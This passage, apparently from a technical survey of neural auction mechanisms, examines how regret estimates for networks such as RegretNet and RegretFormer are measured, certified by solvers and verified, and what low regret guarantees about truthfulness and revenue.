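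Tightening the budget hardly helped. In the 2×2 auction, a budget ten times smaller cut the regret found by RegretFormer's own procedure from 0.59 to 0.04 thousandths, but the regret found by the guided search fell only from 21.65 to 18.31 thousandths, so the training search had missed most of the regret. RegretFormer's revenue lead over RegretNet at equal budgets is not good evidence of a better auction design, because the real regrets may have been far from equal.

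The cause is less clear. It could be gradient masking, because RegretFormer was trained against coarse steps and the finer ones found much more. RegretFormer also differs from RegretNet in its attention layers and its regret budget. You et al. tested RegretNet only with its original penalty, so their results don't show whether the layers, the budget or the combination is responsible.

A poor search can't explain the large figures, because it only makes regret look smaller. They could still come from a programming error or from reports outside the permitted range. For RegretFormer, the random changes to the starting points had a standard deviation of 0.6, which would often push a value below 0 or above 1. You and colleagues describe their method as projected gradient ascent, which moves such values back into the range. ALGnet's procedure, which doesn't use these altered starts, had also found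 a regret of 144 thousandths.

The network that You and colleagues tested is probably not the one that Ivanov and colleagues tested. For the 3×10 auction, Ivanov and colleagues reported a regret of 1.79 thousandths, but You and colleagues got 5.17 thousandths with what they describe as the same test settings. The revenue figures also differ slightly. You and colleagues may have trained new networks with the published code. If so, the original networks might have more hidden regret or less. Ivanov and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

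The paper also contains some inconsistencies:

- The text gives RegretFormer's increase in the 3×10 auction as "over 40 times", although the figures imply 71. In a shorter version for the AAMAS conference in May 2026, You and colleagues changed this to "over 70 times".
- The text describes RegretNet's results as nearly identical in all settings, but its regret in the 5×10 auction rose by 11%.
- For ALGnet's 3×10 auction, the long search found 4.78 thousandths in 47.6 hours according to one table, and 4.72 in 4.26 hours according to another.
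- The guided search of ALGnet's 5×10 auction found 5.25 in one table and 5.19 in another. The second table gives 5.25 for RegretNet, so two entries may have changed places.

None of these changes the overall picture, but the running times deserve some caution.

Revenue provides a check that doesn't depend on any search for lies. Truthful 2×2 auctions have a certified revenue limit of 0.892, so an auction that earns more must reward some lies. The RegretFormer that You and colleagues tested at the looser budget earned 0.902, and a RegretNet that Jiang and colleagues tested earned 0.908. However, an auction can earn less than the limit and still reward lying. At the tighter budget, RegretFormer earned 0.862 but had a regret of 0.018. With three bidders and two items, RegretNet earned 1.111, just under the limit of 1.120, and still had measurable regret.

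### Changing a network from the inside

A better search can show that a network rewards lying, but not which part of the network is responsible. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts in CITransNet in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks CITransNet's internal activity into simpler components called features. At most 32 of the 512 features are active for any pair of bidder and item. The researchers then switched individual features off, halved them or doubled them, and measured how the auction changed.

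In an auction with two bidders and five items, 165 features steadily raised or lowered an outcome such as revenue or the share of value that a bidder pays. Kong and colleagues repeated the search for misreports at each setting of these features. Estimated regret rose significantly with the strength of 26 features and fell significantly with the strength of 17. The largest increases came from features that let a winning bidder keep more of the value she receives. Doubling one of these raised estimated regret by 0.033. The largest reduction was much smaller, about 0.0009 per unit of feature strength.

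These experiments could eventually help designers repair a network instead of retraining it, but the regret measurements are weak. Kong and colleagues used three rounds of 20 starts, with 200 steps of 0.001 each. With Adam, 200 such steps can move a reported value by only about 0.2. Similar settings had missed most of CITransNet's regret in tests by You and colleagues.

When doubling a feature raises estimated regret, it may therefore have created a profitable lie, or it may only have created a slope that leads the search to a lie that was already profitable. Likewise, a feature that seems to reduce regret may only hide it from the search. Kong and colleagues used the same starting reports at every setting, which reduces random variation but doesn't solve this problem. They acknowledge that their estimate can't exceed the true regret, but the difference between two such estimates can be too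 high or too low. A guided search at each setting would make the results much more convincing.

### What a credible test should report

A regret figure means little without the step size, the number of steps, the number of starts and how the tester chose them. The tester should increase the number of steps and starts until the estimate stops rising, and publish the whole curve for at least one coarse and one fine step size, since RegretFormer looked much more truthful with steps of 0.1 than with steps of 0.001. The test search should differ from the training search, because training may have left profitable misreports that the training search can't find.

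The single-item bound should appear next to every estimate, because it is quick to compute and any estimate below it is certainly wrong. The guided search is a sensible default for large auctions, as long as it includes some random starts for every network. For two-item auctions, an exhaustive search is slow but possible, and it would show whether a faster method works on a given network. You et al. report this comparison only for ALGnet, although it mattered more for RegretFormer.

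Papers that compare several networks should apply the same searches to all of them and keep the highest regret found for each. They should also try the misreports found for each network on the others, which takes almost no compute once the searches are done.

Researchers should publish the trained network and the most profitable misreports they found. Finding a profitable misreport can take days, but anyone can check one by evaluating the network twice, once with the truthful report and once with the misreport. Anyone who finds a more profitable misreport can show that it is more profitable in the same way, whatever search method they used.

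## Can the most profitable misreport be found exactly?

A search can find a profitable misreport but can't prove that no better one exists. In 2020, Curry and colleagues solved this problem for small auctions by converting the trained network into a form that an optimization solver can handle. The solver finds the most profitable misreport and proves that no other report gains more. The method is slow, and each run covers only one bidder on one valuation profile. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues verified truthfulness for every possible set of bids at once, but only in auctions of a single item or identical items.

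### Turning a network into linear constraints

The method relies on a common type of network unit called a ReLU, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. The unit is on and outputs the sum if the sum is positive, and otherwise it is off and outputs 0. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is a linear function, and finding the best report is an easy linear program. The search is difficult because different reports switch on different units.

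Mixed-integer programming handles this by giving each unit a variable δ that must be either 0 or 1. Suppose t always lies between −0.4 and 0.6. The unit's output y must then satisfy four constraints:

y ≥ 0

y ≥ t

y ≤ 0.6δ

y ≤ t + 0.4(1 − δ).

If δ = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, and the second allows this only when t ≤ 0. If δ = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal t, and the first allows this only when t ≥ 0. The constraints therefore reproduce the unit exactly. To certify a bidder's regret, the solver fixes her true values and the others' reports, treats her own report as a variable, and maximizes her utility. The certified regret is this maximum minus her utility from reporting truthfully.

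A network with 128 units has 2^128 patterns, too many to try one by one. The solver starts by letting each δ take any value between 0 and 1. In the example, a sum of 0.1 could then produce any output from 0.1 to 0.3. This relaxed problem is a linear program, and its solution gives an upper bound on the bidder's best gain. The solver then picks a unit, sets its δ to 0 in one branch and to 1 in another, and solves the linear program for each. It keeps splitting, and drops any branch whose bound is no higher than the gain from the best misreport found so far. When no branches remain, that misreport is optimal. If the solver stops early, the highest remaining bound is still an upper limit on regret, which gradient search cannot provide.

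A unit that stays on, or stays off, for every possible report needs no δ, so Curry and colleagues tried a training penalty that discourages switching.

### Making an auction fit the solver

RegretNet's softmax uses exponentials, which linear constraints cannot represent exactly. Curry and colleagues replaced it with sparsemax, which subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to 0, with the amount set so that the results add up to 1. Scores of 1, 0.6 and 0 become probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, whereas softmax would give 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18. Sparsemax is piecewise linear, so the solver can represent it much as it represents a ReLU. The payment network also used a smooth S-shaped function to keep each payment fraction between 0 and 1, which they replaced with straight segments.

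The payment was harder to encode. RegretNet charges a bidder a fraction of the value she reported for what she gets, and both the fraction and the allocation depend on her report. The formula therefore multiplies variables together, which a linear program does not allow. The value she receives stays linear because her true values are fixed.

Curry and colleagues tried two solutions. The first keeps the formula and uses Gurobi, a solver that can find the global maximum even with products of variables. This preserves individual rationality but is usually slower. The second lets the network output each payment directly, which removes the products but also the guarantee that no truthful bidder overpays. They added a penalty for overcharging, which made training unstable, so they also trained the network to imitate an ordinary RegretNet. The resulting auctions overcharged truthful bidders on about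 5% of profiles, by at most 0.0083.

### What the certificates found

The table compares the regret found by a 1,000-step gradient search with the certified regret. "Fraction" networks keep RegretNet's payment formula, "direct" networks output payments directly, and "stable" networks were trained with the penalty on switching units.

| Auction and network | Bidder | Estimated regret | Certified regret | Ratio | Seconds per certificate |
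|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×2, fraction | 1 | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.73 | 25.6 |
| 1×2, fraction, stable | 1 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.70 | 7.2 |
| 1×2, direct, stable | 1 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| 2×2, fraction | 1 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.64 | 13.9 |
| 2×2, fraction | 2 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.68 | 17.4 |
| 2×2, fraction, stable | 1 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.63 | 5.8 |
| 2×2, fraction, stable | 2 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.68 | 7.5 |
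| 2×2, direct, stable | 1 | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.53 | 5.5 |
| 2×2, direct, stable | 2 | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.67 | 2.5 |

The regret estimated by the search was between 53% and 84% of the regret certified by the solver, even though these auctions have only two items. Curry and colleagues averaged the estimated regret over 3,000 random profiles and the certified regret over a different 1,000, but sampling error in the ratios is only about 5%, too small to explain the gap.

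The gap does not measure how much a better search would have missed. The search appears to have started only once per profile, from the truthful report. Sparsemax may also have made the search harder. When a bidder's probability of winning an item is exactly 0, a small change in her score usually leaves it at 0, so the search has no slope to follow.

Regret also varied widely between profiles. In the 2×2 auctions, it was close to zero on most profiles but around 0.1 on a few, roughly ten times the average. In a 1×2 auction, the best misreport was often far from the truth, although the largest gain was only 0.014.

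The networks that Curry and colleagues could certify were less truthful than the original RegretNet, whose estimated regret in the same settings was below 0.001. The researchers did not know whether this was because they had changed the architecture or because of how they had tuned the training. With one bidder and two items, their networks earned between 0.568 and 0.593, more than the 0.55 that the best truthful mechanism earns.

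Certification slowed sharply as the number of items grew. With direct payments, a certificate took an average of 5 seconds for three bidders and two items, 72 seconds for three bidders and three items, and 161 seconds for two bidders and three items. Extra bidders matter less because only one bidder's report varies, and that report contains one value per item. A single layer of 128 ReLUs can divide the possible reports into at most 8,257 linear pieces with two items, but up to 349,633 with three. Curry and colleagues could not fully explain why two bidders took longer than three, but suggested that the networks may have differed.

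### Why a certificate does not cover the whole auction

Each certificate is exact, but only for one bidder on one valuation profile. The averages in the table are therefore still estimates from a random sample. If one profile in 10,000 offers a very profitable lie, a sample of 1,000 will miss it about nine times out of ten. Certifying larger samples is slow. Dütting and colleagues tested RegretNet on 10,000 profiles, and certifying that many for both bidders in the 2×3 auction would take about 37 days on the desktop processor that Curry and colleagues used.

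The solver could instead look for the worst profile by treating the true values as variables too. It would then need two copies of the network, one for the truth and one for the lie. The bidder's true values would also multiply the allocation probabilities, so the problem would no longer be linear, even for networks with direct payments. With a regret-trained network, the solver would probably find the auction's worst regret rather than prove the auction truthful, because training rarely removes every profitable lie on every profile.

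*Worst-Case VCG Redistribution Mechanism Design Based on the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Guo, 2023) shows, for a different problem, that searching for the worst profile can reveal much worse outcomes than random sampling does. In that problem, a group decides whether to build a public project, such as a bridge, using rules that are truthful by construction. The designer wants to guarantee as large a share as possible of the best achievable total utility. For one mechanism with ten participants, the lowest share across 10,000 random profiles was 0.765, but an exact solver found a profile where it was 0.685.

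Guo also trained the networks on the worst profiles that the solver found. For four and five participants, this produced mechanisms within 0.0001 of the theoretical upper limits, which nobody had previously reached.

### Checking every set of bids at once

When there is only one item, the solver can check truthfulness without calculating regret, because the payments follow from the allocation. In a deterministic auction, the allocation only has to be monotone, meaning that a winner who raises her bid still wins. The winner pays the lowest bid that would have won. Checking monotonicity involves neither true values nor payments, so the solver doesn't have to handle products of variables.

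In the networks that Guo and colleagues trained, each bidder and the seller get a score, and the highest score wins the item. The solver uses two copies of the network with the same bids, except that bidder i bids b_i in the first and a higher amount b_i′ in the second. It maximizes b_i′ − b_i under the condition that she wins in the first copy and loses to a particular rival, or to the seller, in the second. If the largest difference is zero, or no such bids exist, she can't lose to that opponent by raising a winning bid. The solver repeats this for every bidder and everyone she could lose to, which takes 4 runs with two bidders and 25 with five. If the network passes every run, it is proven monotonic for every possible set of bids.

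Guo and colleagues applied this to bidders with correlated values. They started from a greedy rule that gives the item to the bidder with the highest marginal profit, which is similar to Myerson's virtual value but takes the other bids into account. Correlation usually makes this rule non-monotone, because raising one bid also changes the other bidders' marginal profits. The rule's expected revenue is still an upper bound on what any truthful auction of this kind can earn.

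They trained a network with two layers of 20 units to imitate the greedy rule. Such a small network cannot copy every detail, so it often smooths out the irregularities that break monotonicity. They then raised a bidder's price wherever this would increase expected revenue. The higher price does not affect truthfulness, because it still depends only on the other bids.

With two bidders, a single training run produced a monotone network for all but two specially constructed distributions. With three to five bidders, at least six out of ten runs succeeded for every distribution.

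### Training on violations and repairing the rest

When a network fails the check, the solver returns the bids that violate monotonicity. Guo and colleagues add these counterexamples to the training data, with the penalty

1,000 × max(0, a_i(b_i, b_-i) − a_i(b_i′, b_-i)),

where a_i is bidder i's probability of winning. During training, the network uses softmax probabilities instead of picking a definite winner, so the penalty has a slope to follow. It is positive whenever the higher bid gives her a lower chance.

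The approach comes from *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues, 2020), which alternates between training and verification for networks whose predictions should rise with certain inputs. The solver searches all profiles and finds a violation if one exists, whereas RegretNet's inner loop looks for misreports only on the sampled profiles.

Training on counterexamples sometimes leaves violations behind or creates new ones, so Guo and colleagues also devised a repair that works on any network. Suppose that, with rival bids fixed, a bidder wins if she bids between 0.4 and 0.5 or above 0.7, and loses otherwise. If winners pay the lowest winning bid, a bidder who values the item at 0.6 can lie by bidding 0.45 and win it for 0.4. The repair uses the solver to find the highest bid that loses, 0.7, and makes that her minimum price. She then wins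 only if she bids more than 0.7, so lying no longer helps.

The repair guarantees truthfulness but can reduce revenue. In the example, the item now goes unsold when she bids between 0.4 and 0.5. The solver must also run again for each new auction, though this is quick with such small networks. GemNet, a network for auctions with several items, similarly adjusts prices after training.

Guo and colleagues tested these tools on two distributions designed to make the greedy rule a poor guide, with 100 training runs on each. The table shows the best revenue from networks that were monotone throughout and the best from networks that never became monotone and relied on the repair.

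| Distribution | Monotone throughout | Never monotone, repaired | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4347 | 0.4441 | 0.4401 |
| Second | 0.4517 | 0.4632 | 0.4678 |

The repaired networks earned over 2% more in both cases, probably because they could follow the greedy rule more closely. But the first result exceeds the upper bound, so luck must have contributed. Each repaired network's revenue has a standard error of about 0.003, and picking the best of many runs favours overestimates. On a more ordinary distribution with five bidders, the two tools did not clearly help.

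### How much revenue the verified auctions earned

Guo and colleagues tested their method on 65 distributions. Forty were random, seven came from magic squares, twelve were designed to be difficult, three came from real bids, and three were continuous formulas. The next table shows how far average revenue fell below the greedy upper bound for some of these groups. The RegretNets had also passed the monotonicity check.

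| Distributions | Guo and colleagues' method | Verified RegretNet | Second-price auction with the best reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 with two bidders | 0.26% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| 10 with three bidders | 0.36% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 10 with five bidders | 0.87% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| 3 from real bids, two bidders | 2.0% | not reported | 22% |

A truthful auction usually cannot reach the greedy bound, so the method's revenue must be even closer to the true optimum than these gaps suggest. The evidence is strong because the auctions are truthful, so none of the revenue comes from hidden regret.

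The comparison with RegretNet is less conclusive. Both methods had the same number of training steps, but RegretNet had to train larger networks, and Guo and colleagues did little tuning for it. RegretNet also needs only sample bids, whereas their method needs the distribution itself. Every RegretNet allocation they reported passed the monotonicity check without training on counterexamples. So in these auctions, training against regret produced allocations compatible with truthful bidding, once the correct payments replaced the network's own.

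The results for real bids also call for some caution. The eBay distribution comes from only 13 auctions in which the same two people bid on handheld computers. Guo and colleagues designed and tested their auctions on the same estimated distribution, so the results do not show how much the designed auctions would earn from future bids.

The method also works when several identical items are for sale and each bidder wants only one. For two items, the average gap was 0.67%, compared with 5.1% for the standard truthful auction with the best reserve. But the solver has to check every group of winners before and after a bid increases. With five bidders and two items, there can be up to 275 combinations instead of 25.

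The main limitation is the size of the networks. The RegretNets had two layers of 50 units in each network, which is small by current standards, and checking one with five bidders took between 21 and 100 minutes. The shortcut also doesn't extend to auctions of different items, where a bidder reports several values and it is not enough to check that raising one of them never makes her lose the corresponding item.

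### Faster and more general verifiers

Newer software can handle some of the functions that Curry and colleagues had to replace. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GenBaB, which encloses each nonlinear function between two straight lines over its current range. If the resulting bounds are too loose to prove a property, GenBaB splits the range and tries again, processing many of the pieces in parallel on a graphics processor. It supports S-shaped functions and products of variables, so it might be able to certify RegretNet without changing the payment formula. On one network built from sine functions, it raised the share of properties verified from 4% to 60%.

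However, Shi and colleagues mostly tested small changes to a given input. A bidder can report any value for every item, so the initial bounds would be much looser and the verifier would need many more splits.

GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Two researchers built the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The competition's new format can describe properties that involve several runs of the same network, as truthfulness does. None of the benchmarks is an auction, but one tests monotonicity in aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have about 13,000 parameters, compared with fewer than 700 in Guo and colleagues' network for five bidders.

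The competition also showed that exact verification still depends on computer arithmetic. In earlier years, the judges accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small numerical tolerance, so two contradictory verdicts could both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules but acknowledge that borderline cases remain. Numerical errors matter little for Curry and colleagues' certificates, since their solver and network differed by at most about 0.000001, but a proof that violations are exactly zero is more sensitive to them.

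Theoretical results suggest that these tools will be useful for auctions. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that checking whether a network's output always rises with an input is exactly as hard as certifying robustness, so the same solvers apply. Guo and colleagues' condition is slightly different, because a winner's score may fall as long as she still wins. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) develop methods for comparing two runs of a network across its whole input space, but both focus on whether similar inputs always produce similar outputs. A test of truthfulness would have to compare reports that are much further apart.

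A complete check of truthfulness exists for a problem without payments. *Search and Verification for Strategyproof Facility Location on Metric Graphs* (Rogowski and Dziubiński, 2026) studies how to place a facility on a network of roads when everyone wants it close to home. Its mechanisms divide the possible reports into finitely many regions. Within each region, the mechanism chooses at random between simple rules, such as building at the second participant's reported location, with probabilities that vary linearly with the reports. Checking truthfulness then reduces to a finite number of tests of whether a quadratic expression is ever negative. The verifier runs these tests in exact arithmetic and either proves truthfulness for all possible locations or returns a case where someone gains by lying.

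Rogowski and Dziubiński had large language models develop the search for good mechanisms and checked the results with the verifier. For three people on a circular road, they certified a truthful mechanism whose expected total distance is at most 1.108 times the minimum. They also proved that no truthful mechanism can guarantee a factor below 1.059. These mechanisms are not neural networks, and their simple structure makes the complete check possible.

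Gradient search is still the usual test for neural auctions with several different items. Kong and colleagues, who also used it, wrote in November 2026 that formal verification "struggles to scale".

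## What does a low regret figure guarantee?

An exact solver gives the regret of one bidder on one valuation profile. Suppose a designer could run it on every profile in a large sample, eliminating search errors, and the average regret was 0.001. That average wouldn't show how much bidders could gain on profiles outside the sample or how unevenly the gains are distributed. It also wouldn't show how much a truthful version of the auction would earn, or how much this one would earn if bidders lied.

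### From the sample to all profiles

Dütting and colleagues proved a theorem about the first of these gaps. Scale the values so that no bundle is worth more than 1 to anyone, and draw L profiles independently. With probability at least 1 − δ, every individually rational auction that the network can represent then satisfies

expected regret ≤ average regret on the sample + 2Δ_L + C × √(log(1/δ)/L).

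Both regret figures are averages per bidder, and C is a constant that does not depend on the distribution. Δ_L measures how varied the network's possible auctions are. The more different auctions a network can represent, the more likely it is that one of them looks truthful on the sample by luck. For a RegretNet with H hidden layers, K nodes per layer, d parameters and n bidders with additive values for m items, Δ_L is at most a constant times

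√(H × d × log(L × W × max(K, mn)) / L),

where W limits the sum of the parameters' absolute values. This shrinks towards zero as L grows, so enough data will eventually make the sample regret reliable.

The bound is too loose to be useful for the networks that Dütting and colleagues trained. Their network for two bidders and two items has about 22,000 parameters and trained on 640,000 profiles. Even with W = 1 and a hidden constant of 1, the formula gives about 1.1, while regret on this scale cannot exceed 1. Bringing 2Δ_L below 0.001 would take several trillion profiles.

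Testing a finished network on new profiles is more informative, because the network can't have adapted to them, but the test can still miss rare profiles where lying brings a large gain. If 10,000 new profiles include none of these, the tester can be 95% confident only that they make up less than about 0.03% of the distribution. If each offered a gain of 1, they could add as much as 0.0003 to expected regret, which is more than the total regret reported for some networks.

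The theorem also defines the sample regret as the exact maximum over all misreports. A gradient search can underestimate that maximum, so the inequality may fail if a designer uses the search's estimate instead. Sampling more profiles doesn't help if the search misses the best misreport on each of them. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, measure the best gain within a finite set of reports on sampled profiles, then bound the error from both the sampling and the finite set. However, they average over the other participants' values before choosing the misreport, so their measure is closer to BIC than to regret.

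### From the average to the worst case

An expected regret of 0.001 can mean a regret of 0.1 on 1% of profiles, or 0.5 on 0.2% of them, and zero on the rest. By Markov's inequality, the share of profiles with a regret of at least t is at most the expected regret divided by t, and the average alone gives no stronger limit. The networks that Curry and colleagues certified had this kind of distribution, with almost no regret on most profiles and about 0.1 on a few.

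Neural networks usually vary smoothly, which limits how narrow a spike in regret can be, but a low average still allows a large spike. Suppose regret changes by at most 2s when every value changes by at most s. In an auction with two bidders and two items, regret could still reach 0.6 in one corner of the four-dimensional space of profiles while averaging 0.001. With more items, the same smoothness limit allows an even higher spike for the same average.

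The average also doesn't show which bidders gain. With five bidders and an average regret of 0.005, one bidder could gain 0.025 while the others gained nothing. Regret is also averaged over each bidder's own values, so a bidder whose values rarely change could profit from misreporting repeatedly. For example, an advertiser who wants the same slots every day may fall into the worst 1% of profiles each time.

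Everything so far assumes the designer has the right distribution. If no profile is more than k times as likely in reality as she assumed, expected regret is at most k times as high. Suppose regret is 0.1 on profiles she expects in 1% of auctions and zero elsewhere. If those profiles make up 20% of real auctions, expected regret is 0.02 instead of 0.001. There is no such limit for profiles that the assumed distribution rules out, such as those with values of 1.5 when it stops at 1.

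Lies by other bidders shift the distribution in the same way. Zero regret on every profile would still guarantee that truthful bidding is optimal, because a bidder with different values could honestly make the same report as a liar. Low average regret gives a weaker guarantee. If a rival bidding on two items always reports half her values, her reports fill only a quarter of the usual range, so a truthful bidder facing her could have four times the measured regret. With ten items, the factor is 1,024.

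Regret doesn't measure vulnerability to collusion either. In a second-price auction where two bidders value the item at 0.8 and 0.5, regret is zero because the auction is exactly truthful. But the lower bidder can agree to report 0. The winner then pays nothing instead of 0.5, and the two can split the saving. A designer who fears collusion therefore needs a different test.

### Turning a one-bidder auction into a truthful one

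If a single-bidder auction has revenue P and expected regret R, with R no larger than P, some truthful auction is guaranteed to earn at least (√P − √R)². Rahme and colleagues credit this result to Noam Nisan, give a short proof, and derive their loss function from it.

The proof treats the auction as a price list. Each report b is a line on the list, with an allocation x(b) and a payment p(b), and the bidder chooses a line by choosing a report. A new auction cuts every price by the same fraction d and gives her whichever line is best for the values she reports. It is truthful because she can't influence the list, and reporting her true values gets her the best line on it. It is also individually rational if the original was, since the line for her true values is now cheaper.

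Suppose a bidder with values v now gets the line for report b. At the old prices, she could gain at most her regret r(v) by switching to that line:

v · x(b) − p(b) ≤ v · x(v) − p(v) + r(v).

At the new prices, she likes it at least as much as her own:

v · x(b) − (1 − d)p(b) ≥ v · x(v) − (1 − d)p(v).

Subtracting the first inequality from the second leaves d × p(b) ≥ d × p(v) − r(v), or

p(b) ≥ p(v) − r(v)/d.

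She pays (1 − d)p(b), so the average revenue is at least (1 − d)(P − R/d). This bound is largest when d = √(R/P), where it equals (√P − √R)².

The discount works because it takes more money off expensive lines than off cheap ones, so a bidder who was nearly indifferent between two lines now leans towards the one that earns the seller more. *Multi-Item Mechanisms without Item-Independence* (2019) uses the same kind of discount for auctions in which nobody can gain more than ε, with d set to √ε. Nisan's version needs only the average regret, the figure researchers report.

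In the one-parameter example with c = 0.8, a bidder who reports b wins with probability b and pays 0.8b². Revenue is 0.267 and regret is 0.0375, so the formula gives a discount of 37.5%. This lowers the price to 0.5b², the price in the truthful auction. Revenue falls to 0.167, which is still above the 0.104 that the formula guarantees.

ALGnet's auction with one bidder and two items has a revenue of 0.555 and a regret of 0.00055. With a 3.1% discount, these figures guarantee a truthful revenue of at least 0.521. That is 5% below the optimum of 0.549 and also below the 0.544 that a seller gets by offering the pair at one fixed price. So even if the regret figure is exact, it doesn't prove that ALGnet learned an auction that earns more than a single price.

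The designer can test how well the discount works by listing the outcomes for a few thousand reports, adding the option of buying nothing, cutting the prices and letting simulated bidders choose from the list. Any fixed list is truthful, whatever the quality of the network that produced it, and the simulation shows how much the list earns.

### How much revenue a little regret can buy

The same formula limits how far an auction can exceed the truthful optimum. Since no truthful auction with one bidder and two items earns more than 0.5492, an auction with regret R can earn at most

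(√0.5492 + √R)².

A regret of 0.001 could therefore raise revenue to as much as 0.597, almost 9% above the optimum. The increase can be 48 times the regret because it grows with the square root of the regret.

The formula can also be used in reverse to calculate the least regret an auction with a given revenue can have, without searching for misreports. The table applies this to published figures for one bidder and two items. The percentages are the regret budgets that Ivanov and colleagues set.

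| Network | Revenue | Reported regret | Least possible regret | Guaranteed truthful revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet, rerun by Rahme and colleagues | 0.552 | 0.00010 | 0.000004 | 0.537 |
| ALGnet | 0.555 | 0.00055 | 0.00002 | 0.521 |
| RegretFormer, 0.1% | 0.571 | 0.00075 | 0.00021 | 0.530 |
| RegretNet, 0.1% | 0.572 | 0.00070 | 0.00023 | 0.533 |
| EquivariantNet, 0.1% | 0.586 | 0.00065 | 0.00060 | 0.548 |

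All of these figures are possible, but EquivariantNet's only barely. If its regret were 0.00065, a 3.3% discount would turn it into a truthful auction with revenue within 0.3% of the optimum. The inequalities in the proof would then have to be almost equalities for nearly every bidder, which seems unlikely for a network not trained for that purpose. More likely, the search missed some of the regret. Ivanov and colleagues also tried RegretFormer's misreports on EquivariantNet in this auction and found a regret of 0.00129, about twice as much, which lowers the guaranteed truthful revenue to 0.532.

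These results also undermine an argument by Dütting and colleagues about RegretNet's lead of 0.016 over the best truthful baseline with two bidders and two items. They considered tiny regret "highly unlikely" to explain that lead because it had added only 0.004 to revenue with one bidder. EquivariantNet later earned 0.037 more than the optimum in the one-bidder auction, though even the higher estimate of its regret is only 0.00129. The extra revenue depends on how well a network exploits the regret it is allowed, so one network's small gain is weak evidence about another's.

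If the one-bidder formula also held for two bidders, a total regret of 0.002 could add as much as 0.085 to the baseline's revenue of 0.862, which is five times RegretNet's lead. Dütting and colleagues made two more comparisons, in which a pair of items could be worth more or less than the two items' separate values combined. RegretNet led by 0.106 and 0.061 in those comparisons, which is also less than the formula would allow. So regret could in principle explain all three leads, though this doesn't show that it did.

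### Why the discount fails with several bidders

With several bidders, each faces her own price list, which depends on the others' reports. If the seller cuts all the prices and lets everyone choose, their choices may conflict. Suppose two bidders both value a lamp at 0.8, and the network gives each an even chance of getting it. After the discount, each may prefer the line on her list for a slightly higher report, which gives her the lamp for certain, but the seller can't give it to both.

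Rationing the lamp afterwards would bring back the incentive to lie, as Wang, Jiang and Parkes (2024) explain in *GemNet*. If the seller reduces one bidder's allocation because of what another bidder chose, the first bidder's report may have influenced that choice, because it helped set the other bidder's prices. She could then misreport to steer her rival towards a different option.

For BIC, researchers have found a way to avoid the conflict. In the version that Wang and colleagues describe, the seller creates several possible stand-ins for each bidder by sampling from the distribution of her values. The bidder competes for a stand-in in a small truthful auction against copies of herself with randomly drawn values. The main auction then runs on the stand-ins' values, and each bidder gets her stand-in's allocation and pays its price. She no longer needs to lie, because the small auction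 is already a search for the report that would serve her best.

This works for BIC because the stand-ins are distributed like real bidders. Each bidder faces the same distribution of rival reports as before, so the conversion gives her no new reason to lie. The argument doesn't extend to DSIC because the replacement changes the individual sets of rival reports, and DSIC requires honesty to be best against every one of them.

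*An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction* (Cai, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2019) showed that such a conversion need not lose much revenue. If no bidder can gain more than ε by misreporting, on average over her rivals' values, the method makes the auction exactly BIC with a revenue loss of at most a constant times n√ε, for n bidders. This bound also depends on the square root of ε, so a tenfold reduction in ε cuts it only to about a third.

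Running a conversion can be harder than proving that one exists. In *The Sample Complexity of Up-to-ε Multi-Dimensional Revenue Maximization*, Gonczarowski and Weinberg (2018) used an earlier conversion only to show that exact and approximate BIC auctions can earn similar revenue. Carrying it out with several bidders would have required a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of items, except in special cases such as identically distributed values. They asked whether a polynomial number could be enough.

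RegretNet's regret figure doesn't quite meet the starting condition for the BIC conversions either. They assume that no type of bidder can gain more than ε by misreporting, but expected regret is an average over types. If a bidder has 100 equally likely types and an expected regret of 0.001, one type could gain 0.1 while the rest gained nothing.

*Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss* (Conitzer and colleagues, 2020) shows how to convert auctions with low expected regret into BIC ones when values are independent and every type is equally likely. For other distributions, it gives a counterexample with only one bidder. The counterexample doesn't contradict Nisan's result, because the conversion must also preserve welfare, the total value participants get from the outcome, and a discount need not. In the basic conversion, the revenue loss can reach ε times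 the total number of types. With two bidders, two items and ten levels per value, that is 200ε, and the guarantee gets worse as the grid gets finer.

### Is conversion to DSIC still an open problem?

Rahme and colleagues called extending Nisan's result to several bidders a major open problem, though they took the BIC results as a sign that it might be possible. Conitzer and colleagues listed among their open questions whether a mechanism with low expected regret can be converted into a DSIC one, even for independent uniform values and even if only revenue matters. Wang and colleagues still knew of no solution in 2024.

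Gonczarowski and Weinberg considered auctions in which no bidder can gain more than ε by misreporting on any profile. They asked whether such auctions can earn much more than exactly truthful ones, and whether there is a procedure for converting them into truthful ones. If they can't earn much more, a designer could trust the revenue of a nearly truthful auction as a guide to what a truthful one can earn, even without a way to build the truthful one.

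The BIC conversions can't settle either question. As Liu and colleagues note, the best DSIC auction with several items can earn strictly less than the best BIC one. A designer who converts a low-regret network to BIC may therefore keep nearly all its revenue and still not know how much of that revenue a DSIC auction could collect. She also gives up the robustness that regret was supposed to measure.

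### Checking revenue against a ceiling

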